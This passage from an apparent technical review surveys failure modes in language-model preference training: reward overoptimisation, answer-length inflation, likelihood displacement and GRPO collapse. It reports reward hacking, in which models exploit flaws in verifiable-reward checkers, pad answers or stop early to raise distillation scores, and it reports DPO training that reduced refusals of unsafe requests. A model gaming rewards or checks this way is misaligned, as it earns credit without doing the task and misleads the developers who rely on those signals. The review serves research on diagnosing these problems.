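Another proposal replaces the KL divergence in the penalty with a chi-squared divergence. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 result shows that this change makes the algorithm provably robust to overoptimisation, which standard DPO is not. KL averages the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An answer that has become 148 times as likely counts as 5 in the first average and 148 in the second, so the chi-squared penalty grows much faster as the model moves away from the reference model.

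### Repeated rounds of feedback

The experiments of 2022 and 2024 optimised against one fixed set of comparisons. Developers often work in rounds instead, repeatedly collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimising again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds would raise the final gold score by $b\,d \log k$, if the constants stayed the same. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,b\,d$, but going from three to four would add only $0.29\,b\,d$.

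Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy (410 million parameters) and small proxy reward models (70 and 160 million). A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. After one round, the gold score turned negative once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, regardless of how the researchers combined the old and new comparisons. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best. For most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four in every design.

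The starting point of each round also mattered, and returning to the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already overoptimised did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The 2022 prediction assumes that distances add up from round to round, which is closer to continuing from the previous policy than to restarting. The shrinking gains agree with the prediction, but the experiment does not confirm its formula.

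### How much optimisation the data can support

The relationship with data that had no clean formula in 2022 now has a candidate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers suits any given prompt, then

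$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

One term comes from the KL limit, since a policy that stays within a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information. The other comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so the data cannot support a larger gain than picking the best relevant answer among them. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The KL budget should therefore grow roughly as $\log(pM)$, because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

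Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and raised the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. Under the formula, that 500-fold increase lifts the ceiling by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The $R^2$ was 0.571 for growth in proportion to $M$ and 0.990 for $\log M$, which fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For that model, the evidence for very slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The square-root form had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies and clean labels.

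These tests picked or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, without training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-$n$ does, so a developer cannot use these numbers to set a safe KL limit for a PPO run.

### Stronger judges and verifiable rewards

Newer training often replaces the single-score reward model with a judge that reasons in text before giving a verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a study of such judges trained with GRPO. They consistently beat answer-only judges on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers optimised policies against the judges. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a judge works under optimisation, much as ranking accuracy was for DPO's implicit reward.

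The survey calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising an imperfect score, but the experiments support a more limited conclusion. Overoptimisation has appeared under every loss that researchers tested for it, although its size varies with the reward model, the data and the method, and the largest IPO models in 2024 hardly showed it. The trained policies in the Gao, Rafailov and Wolf experiments had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the fitted curves are a weak basis for predicting where a much larger model's quality would peak.

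Verifiable rewards remove the learned judge, but a program that checks answers is still a proxy for quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained with RLVR exploit flaws in the checking procedure, earning more reward without doing the intended task better. For example, if the instruction is to write a useful summary in exactly three paragraphs, a program can count the paragraphs but cannot measure the summary's usefulness. Earlier attempts to fix this problem added a second check alongside the program, either a preference-trained reward model or a language model that checks whether the answer meets the intent of the request. Both bring a learned judge back into training and require extra memory and computing time.

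## Answers that grow too long

Training on preferences tends to make answers longer, often without making them better. Longer answers take more compute to generate and more time to read, and a model that fails to stop can hit its token limit before it gives a result. Researchers have reported the problem with PPO, DPO, GRPO, on-policy distillation and rubric rewards. The symptom looks similar each time, but the causes differ. Some of the growth comes from preference data in which longer answers are preferred slightly more often, some from the loss, and some from implementation details, such as which token marks the end of an answer.

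### PPO and reward models that favour length

By 2023 at least six papers had reported that RLHF lengthens answers. The earliest was OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. Singhal, Xu and colleagues wrote in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that the field had largely dismissed the lengthening as an artefact of PPO. They set out to measure how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (questions with human judgments), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-generated preferences). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

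To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but the gain within bins was only 0.02, so about 98% of the improvement came from moving to longer answers. Length accounted for 73% of the improvement on RLCD and 47% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before PPO. The WebGPT figure is the least reliable, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty the lengths overlapped more, and length still explained 85% of the gain.

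Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained on length alone:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward peaks at 1 when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens, regardless of its content. On WebGPT, where $L = 156$, any 78-token answer scores 0.5. Language models prompted to imitate human annotators compared each method's answers with those of the model before PPO, on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's win rate against that model.

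| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

With 500 prompts the sampling error is about two percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. The judges may themselves favour long answers, but that can't explain everything. On WebGPT the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than they won, while the length-only PPO model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy reached the target length by adding description.

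The bias in the data was small. Always picking the longer answer would match the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The researchers followed individual training pairs to see how this happened. The reward models learned little from most pairs and gave both answers nearly the same score. When they did make a confident prediction, right or wrong, it usually favoured the longer answer.

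Fixes applied during PPO, such as a length penalty or a stronger KL term, shortened the answers but lowered the reward somewhat. None brought the answers back to their original length, and the strictest fixes often stopped the reward from rising. Balancing the preference data so that longer answers won as often as they lost gave the best single result, on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. It worked poorly on WebGPT, where the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD, where the reward model's correlation with length hardly changed. The main cause in this generation was thus bias in the preference data, which the reward models greatly amplified.

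### DPO doubles the length of its training answers

DPO has no separate reward model to amplify a bias, but its answers also grew longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogues (5% longer), and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries (8% longer). The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still with a smaller $\beta$.

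Their remedy subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward and then repeats the derivation of DPO. With $s(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of policy to reference model, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w) - \beta s(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

When the preferred answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy needs to change less. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer has an initial gradient weight of 0.27, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the initial weight is 0.73.

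Answers from the regularised models stayed close to the length of the starting model's. At the same $\beta$, their win rates as judged by GPT-4 did not change by a statistically significant amount, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, a bias that some benchmarks now correct for. The benefit was larger when Park and colleagues compared answers of equal length. Regularised models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers as short as those from ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$ and had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

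Park and colleagues write in their abstract, "For the first time, we study the length problem in the DPO setting". They cite Singhal and colleagues for the same problem in RLHF, and theirs may well have been the first study devoted to it in DPO. But the July 2024 revision of *A Long Way to Go* cites two reports from 2023 that had already linked DPO to longer answers.

A lead of 5% in the data seems too small to explain a doubling. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, located a second cause in DPO's loss. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

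$$s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training has raised the log-probability of every token in a preferred answer by 0.01, the implicit reward, before multiplying by $\beta$, is 1 for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 400-token answer. The gradient also has one term per token, so long preferred answers have more influence on the policy at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight. Later, DPO's weighting partly offsets this by shrinking the update for pairs with a wide margin.

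Lu and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of 27,000 comparisons, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They took the results as evidence that DPO overstates the reward gap in the first set and understates it in the second. Their fix, SamPO, randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer before computing the sums. They reported improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

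SimPO had already removed the dependence by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length. In the example above, both answers would score 0.01. Lu and colleagues preferred sampling because averaging smooths away differences between tokens. They cited Singhal and Park, and presented the loss as a source of bias in addition to the data bias those papers described.

### GRPO divides by length

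Averaging over tokens removes a length bias in DPO but creates one in GRPO. DPO's log-ratio grows with the length of the answer, and dividing by length corrects for this. GRPO's advantage is a single number for the whole answer, regardless of length, so dividing it by length introduces a dependence on length.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and verifiable rewards directly after pretraining, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the factor $1/|y_i|$ in the GRPO loss could explain part of this growth. Many researchers had welcomed the longer answers, usually interpreting them as a sign that the model was learning to reason and to check its own work.

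| Answer | Advantage | Tokens | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | −1 | 100 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 1,000 | −0.001 |
| Correct, short | +1 | 100 | +0.01 |
| Correct, long | +1 | 1,000 | +0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. The reward comes from a program that checks the final result, so this bias doesn't come from a judge that prefers long answers.

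GRPO's other normalisation, by the standard deviation of rewards within a group, gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy. If one answer out of eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and if four are correct, it is 0.5. The same distance from the group's average therefore counts 1.5 times as much in the first case.

The fix, which Liu and colleagues named Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), deletes both divisions. It maintained performance and stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model trained this way for 27 hours on eight A100 processors scored 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

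Liu and colleagues found that several popular open-source versions of PPO, which predates GRPO, all divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspected that developers had carried the habit over from pretraining, where text is packed into contexts of one fixed length and averaging over tokens only divides the loss by a constant. Because answers vary in length, the same averaging introduces a bias. This error in PPO code then became part of GRPO's published loss. It may also have contributed to the longer answers that researchers saw with PPO, though measurements on reward models show a strong length bias independent of any such code. Liu and colleagues cited three 2025 projects that had reproduced DeepSeek's result as earlier observations of the trend toward longer answers.

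### Sudden growth in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation scores each token by $a_t = \log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$, which is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained three student-teacher pairs on mathematics this way, with students of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy improved at first. At that stage, about half of the smaller student's answers and just under a quarter of the larger student's ran into the token limit. Then, within about 30 training steps, nearly all answers did. Many now ended in loops, which the researchers detected by compressing the last 10,000 characters of each answer. The share that shrank more than tenfold rose from near zero to between 30% and 60%, and validation accuracy dropped sharply at the same time.

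Repetitive text is easy to predict, so once an answer starts looping, both models assign high probability to another repetition. The teacher's probability rises more, which raises $a_t$. After the collapse, about 30% of tokens were repetitive, and their average score was four to nine times that of other tokens. Each update made loops more likely, so the next batch of answers contained more of them.

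Luo and colleagues stabilised training with a KL penalty towards the initial student and by also training on complete worked solutions. The penalty alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. Some of that gain may come just from training on good solutions, since supervised fine-tuning without distillation reached 31.9%. They cite Dr. GRPO and DAPO, another 2025 revision of GRPO, but describe their own finding as a "qualitatively distinct" problem. They cite neither Singhal nor Park.

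### Padding and stopping early

In July 2026 Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, described a length exploit that works in both directions. Both versions come from averaging the token scores over an answer. Suppose the real reasoning takes $n$ tokens and its scores add up to a negative number $S$. If the student then writes $m$ tokens of filler with an average score of $f$, the average for the whole answer is

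$$\frac{S + m f}{n + m}$$

A total score of −100 over 1,000 tokens gives an average of −0.1 per token. Adding 9,000 filler tokens that score about zero raises the average to about −0.01. The same arithmetic applies to GRPO's long wrong answers.

An answer that stops after a stock opening sentence can also have a higher average score than a complete solution, because the teacher usually assigns high probability to the opening, while the reasoning that follows is more likely to contain tokens with negative scores. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter student, answers lengthened until the system cut them off. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and a base model as the student, answers were very short by the end of training and contained no real solution. In both runs, the average score rose while accuracy fell.

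Wang and colleagues tried two fixes that needed no extra computation. One clipped extreme scores, and the other replaced each score with $\mathrm{sign}(a_t)\log(1+|a_t|)$, which turns −10 into −2.4. With the smaller teacher, the base student's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 28.1% without a fix, 28.6% with clipping and 30.4% with the logarithm. With the larger teacher, it was 26.7%, 28.1% and 26.8%, respectively. Both fixes change individual token scores but still average over length, so they weaken the incentive without removing it. The paper cites Luo and DAPO, but not Singhal, Park or Dr. GRPO, which had made the padding argument 16 months earlier.

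### End tokens that don't match

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Many base models use an end-of-document token, while their post-trained versions mostly use an end-of-message token. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (September 2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues showed that this difference alone can teach a student model not to stop.

Suppose the student gives its end token a probability of 0.8. The teacher would also stop here, but it gives 0.9 to a different end token and only 0.001 to the student's. The student's token then scores $\log(0.001/0.8) \approx -6.7$, a heavy penalty for stopping at the right moment. The student rarely learns to use the teacher's end token, because the teacher scores only tokens that the student writes. In the main experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model as the student, the probability of the teacher's end token was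 about $10^{-11}$. The probability of the student's end token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero during training. Many answers reached a correct result early, then repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

The obvious repair, telling the software to stop at either token, made almost no difference because the student hardly ever produced the new token and the loss kept penalising the old one. Three repairs to the probabilities worked on Qwen3. The most general adds up the probabilities of all end tokens and treats them as one action. In the example, the teacher's total is 0.901, so the score for stopping becomes $\log(0.901/0.8) \approx +0.12$. This repair also shortened answers substantially in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although Llama's were still much longer than the teacher's. The Gemma models had identical lists of permitted end tokens and differed only in which one they favoured,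 so comparing configuration files would not have revealed the problem.

Yang and colleagues did not claim to explain every case. One student started from the pretraining checkpoint of K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. Late in the run, it stopped ending its answers, even with the correction. The researchers also derived a smaller bias that remains when the end tokens match. Scoring each token separately ignores disagreement with the teacher on later tokens, so it pushes the student less towards stopping than the full KL divergence would. Their paper cites Luo and Wang, but not Dr. GRPO, Singhal or Park.

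A teacher can also discourage stopping because it writes very long answers. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei et al., 2026) used a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens and capped its students' training answers at 32,000 or fewer. Ignoring the teacher's scores on end tokens helped for a while, but late in training the share of answers cut off at the limit still rose sharply. A KL penalty towards the initial student, as in the original RLHF objective, brought that share close to zero. Liu and colleagues had left this penalty out of their GRPO experiments, reasoning that a program's check of an answer stays reliable however far the policy drifts, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a teacher's probabilities.

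### The teacher as a reward model

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, offered a more general account in October. For a fixed set of partial answers, minimising the KL divergence from student to teacher is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big] + \text{the student's entropy}$$

where entropy measures how evenly the student spreads its probability. The teacher's log-probability therefore acts as a reward, and like any learned reward it can be wrong. The table shows one pair, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter base student, on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

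| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The training loss had converged normally, and the teacher hardly ever wrote such long answers itself. But the problem was visible before training began. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's average score and divided them into ten groups, the answers in the top group tended to be long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. In another teacher-student pair, developers had made the teacher by further training the student's starting model. There, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct. That student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, and its answers became somewhat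 shorter.

This closely resembles the 2023 finding that reward model scores tracked length before PPO began. Cui and colleagues cite Dr. GRPO, Luo and Wang, but not Singhal or Park.

They tested two remedies on the failing pair. Excluding answers that reached the limit raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers then contributed to training. Starting from a fine-tuned student gave 16.4%, but that student was better to begin with. Yang and colleagues had used the same teacher and student models, so mismatched end tokens may have contributed to this collapse. The success of fine-tuning doesn't settle whether they did, because fine-tuning probably also teaches the student the teacher's end token. In K2-Horizon, the fine-tuned checkpoint's choice of end token was already close to the teacher's.

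| Method | Symptom | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Answers up to 2.3 times as long | Data: longer answers win slightly more often, and the reward model amplifies this | Balance the data by length (clear success on one dataset of three) |
| DPO | Answers about twice as long as those in the data | Data: a lead of 5–8% for preferred answers. Loss: log-ratios add up over tokens | A length term in the loss; equal samples of tokens; SimPO's average per token |
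| GRPO | Wrong answers keep getting longer | Loss: division by answer length, an error already present in PPO code | Remove the division |
| On-policy distillation | Sudden growth, with loops | Loss: the teacher's probabilities give high scores to repetitive text | KL penalty towards the initial student; worked solutions; excluding cut-off answers |
| On-policy distillation | Padding, or stopping too early | Loss: averaging token scores over the answer | Clip or compress extreme scores |
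| On-policy distillation | Failure to stop after a correct answer | Implementation: student and teacher use different end tokens | Treat all end tokens as one action |

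## Good answers that become less likely during training

Likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers the probability of the answers it was meant to favour. Researchers had reported it in DPO by February 2024, nine months after the method appeared, and found a related problem in GRPO in 2025. In DPO, likelihood displacement and overoptimisation both arise because the loss constrains only the gap between the two answers in a pair.

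### How the loss improves while both probabilities drop

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. A labeller preferred A to B, and C never appears in the data. The table shows the starting model and two policies that training could produce, with DPO's loss at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) | A-to-B ratio | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.693 |
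| A falls | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.585 |
| A rises | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.585 |

When A falls to 0.10, it loses two thirds of its probability, but B loses an even larger share, so the ratio of A to B rises from 1 to 10. The loss improves by the same amount as when A rises to 0.50. The model now gives answer C 89% of the time, although nobody has judged it.

The loss is also more sensitive to the rejected answer, because its slope with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the preferred answer A has probability 0.10 and the rejected answer B has 0.01, a small change in B's probability moves the loss ten times as much as an equal change in A's. Cho, Oh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking DPO* (2025) that this is why rejected answers come to dominate training.

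*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the effect in GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, after training on 100 pairs of dialogue answers. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, while that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9, widening the gap from 11.7 to 128.6. This took 1,000 passes over the data, far more than a normal run, but the preferred answers had already dropped to −280.5 after 100. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, the preferred answers' implicit reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined markedly after step 1,000, so a check early in the run would have missed the decline.

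Some researchers argued that DPO must make preferred answers less likely, although later experiments found data on which it made them more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument of this kind. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so these answers resemble its own output. Averaged over samples from the reference model, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of such samples. This result does not carry over to preferred answers, because they are not a random sample of the reference model's output.

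### DPO-Positive and other added terms

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed an early repair, DPO-Positive, in February 2024. It adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $s(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of policy to reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta s(y_w) - \beta s(y_l) - \beta\lambda \max(0, -s(y_w))\big)\Big]$$

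According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues set the penalty weight $\lambda$ between 5 and 500. With $\lambda = 5$, the policy that lowers A to 0.10 has a loss of 0.865, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.693. But lowering B to about 0.00004 while A stays at 0.10 reduces the loss to 0.585, so the penalty discourages a drop in A without ruling it out. Cho and colleagues make the general objection that the loss can still reach its minimum when the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, even if the preferred answer becomes no more likely.

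A more common fix adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Meta used this term for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia used it for Nemotron-4. The weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. DPO's upward push on the preferred answer is at most $\beta$ and shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, while the supervised push stays at $\alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised push is at least ten times as strong, so the model mostly learns to imitate the preferred answers and may move far from the reference model.

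Cho and colleagues' alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer, B, with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture cannot reach zero, so lowering B's probability eventually stops reducing the loss. If the two models are weighted equally, the probability of the preferred answer, A, could not fall below half its starting value, or 0.15 in the example. The proof assumes a dataset with one pair and a loss that falls at every step.

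Keeping the preferred answer likely does not prevent every side effect. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a supervised term largely kept the preferred answers' probability from falling, but the model still got worse at tasks outside its training target. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correcting for the number of comparisons.

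### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and studied where the missing probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, the initial fine-tuning, or having many training examples or many tokens. To test these explanations, the researchers trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, and used one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

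| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |

The last row is benign even though it has the largest fall. The other three are catastrophic, and in each the preferred and rejected answers have similar meanings. The researchers also found displacement with IPO and in base models without initial fine-tuning.

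Their explanation uses the vector that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. Training on one pair changes the log-probability of any other token in proportion to the inner product of its vector with the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors, plus a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the first number in each vector represents disagreement and the second an unrelated feature, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1, 1), Nope at (1, 0.5) and Yes at (−1, −0.5). If No is preferred to Never, the difference is (0, −1), because both express disagreement equally and that part cancels out. The inner product is +0.5 for Yes and −0.5 for Nope, so Yes gains even though it means the opposite of the preferred answer.

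Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse them less often. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two answers to each request and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the better one. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

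To find the pairs responsible, the researchers derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the vector that the network computes at each position in the text before it predicts the next token. If $H^+$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

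A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data, before any training. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, middling or high scores. The higher the scores, the more the preferred answers' log-probability fell, but on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Edit distance, the similarity measure Pal and colleagues had suggested, did not predict the fall.

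The raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is the longer one, so removing high-scoring pairs would leave a larger share whose preferred answer is longer. Razin and colleagues therefore corrected the score for length before filtering the refusal data. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates. Keeping all the data and adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but improved them less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so the filter had to discard most of the data.

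Pairs can also interfere with one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely, as their theory for unrelated answers predicts. One step on a whole batch made many preferred answers less likely, which they attribute partly to answers in the batch having similar meanings. Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers become less likely when training on a single prompt, but over a longer run, so the two results are compatible.

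### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

GRPO does not use a fixed file of pairs, but it also lowers the probability of some answers in order to favour others. In May 2025, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, defined lazy likelihood displacement as a case in which a correct answer $y^+$ satisfies

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+ \mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+ \mid x) + \epsilon$$

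for a small $\epsilon \ge 0$. The definition is looser than the one for DPO, because it includes correct answers whose probability rises, but only slightly.

The researchers tested three models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and the researchers kept only the questions that had both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. Many correct answers gained little, and with the DeepSeek model a significant share lost probability. When they set the negative advantages to zero, so that the model learned only from correct answers, the gains were often several times as large.

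Good answers became less likely mostly because of wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong answer listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of the final set, giving a count of eight instead of nine. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so it penalised the correct steps along with the mistake.

Ignoring wrong answers altogether during training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Deng and colleagues instead again used hidden embeddings, this time to score each token in a wrong answer by how much penalising it would hold back the likelihood of the correct answers. They call this score negative token hidden reward (NTHR), and they reduced the penalty on the tokens where it was highest. In the one-update test, this raised the correct answers' gains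 in likelihood on every question.

The accuracy gains were less certain. Across five training runs, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The largest gain, for the 3-billion-parameter model, came from a 12.5-point rise on one competition test, or five questions out of 40. Scores on two of the other four benchmarks fell.

Deng and colleagues called the phenomenon "previously unrecognized" in GRPO, but they also said that it mirrors the problem in DPO. They cited Pal and Razin, and extended Razin's theorem from pairs to groups of answers. Their paper carried earlier knowledge forward, unlike the 2026 papers on length in on-policy distillation. Shared authorship probably helped, since two of the researchers, Ren and Sutherland, had published an analysis in 2024 of how DPO squeezes probability out of most answers and into the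 most likely one. Later work has taken up the new term, including *ANCORA* (2026), which applies it to models that generate their own practice questions.

### Collapse in search agents

In December 2025, an overlapping team studied the same problem in models that use a search engine. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by alternating between writing queries and reading the results. Under ordinary GRPO, all four versions they tried collapsed within 300 steps, with rewards dropping to zero.

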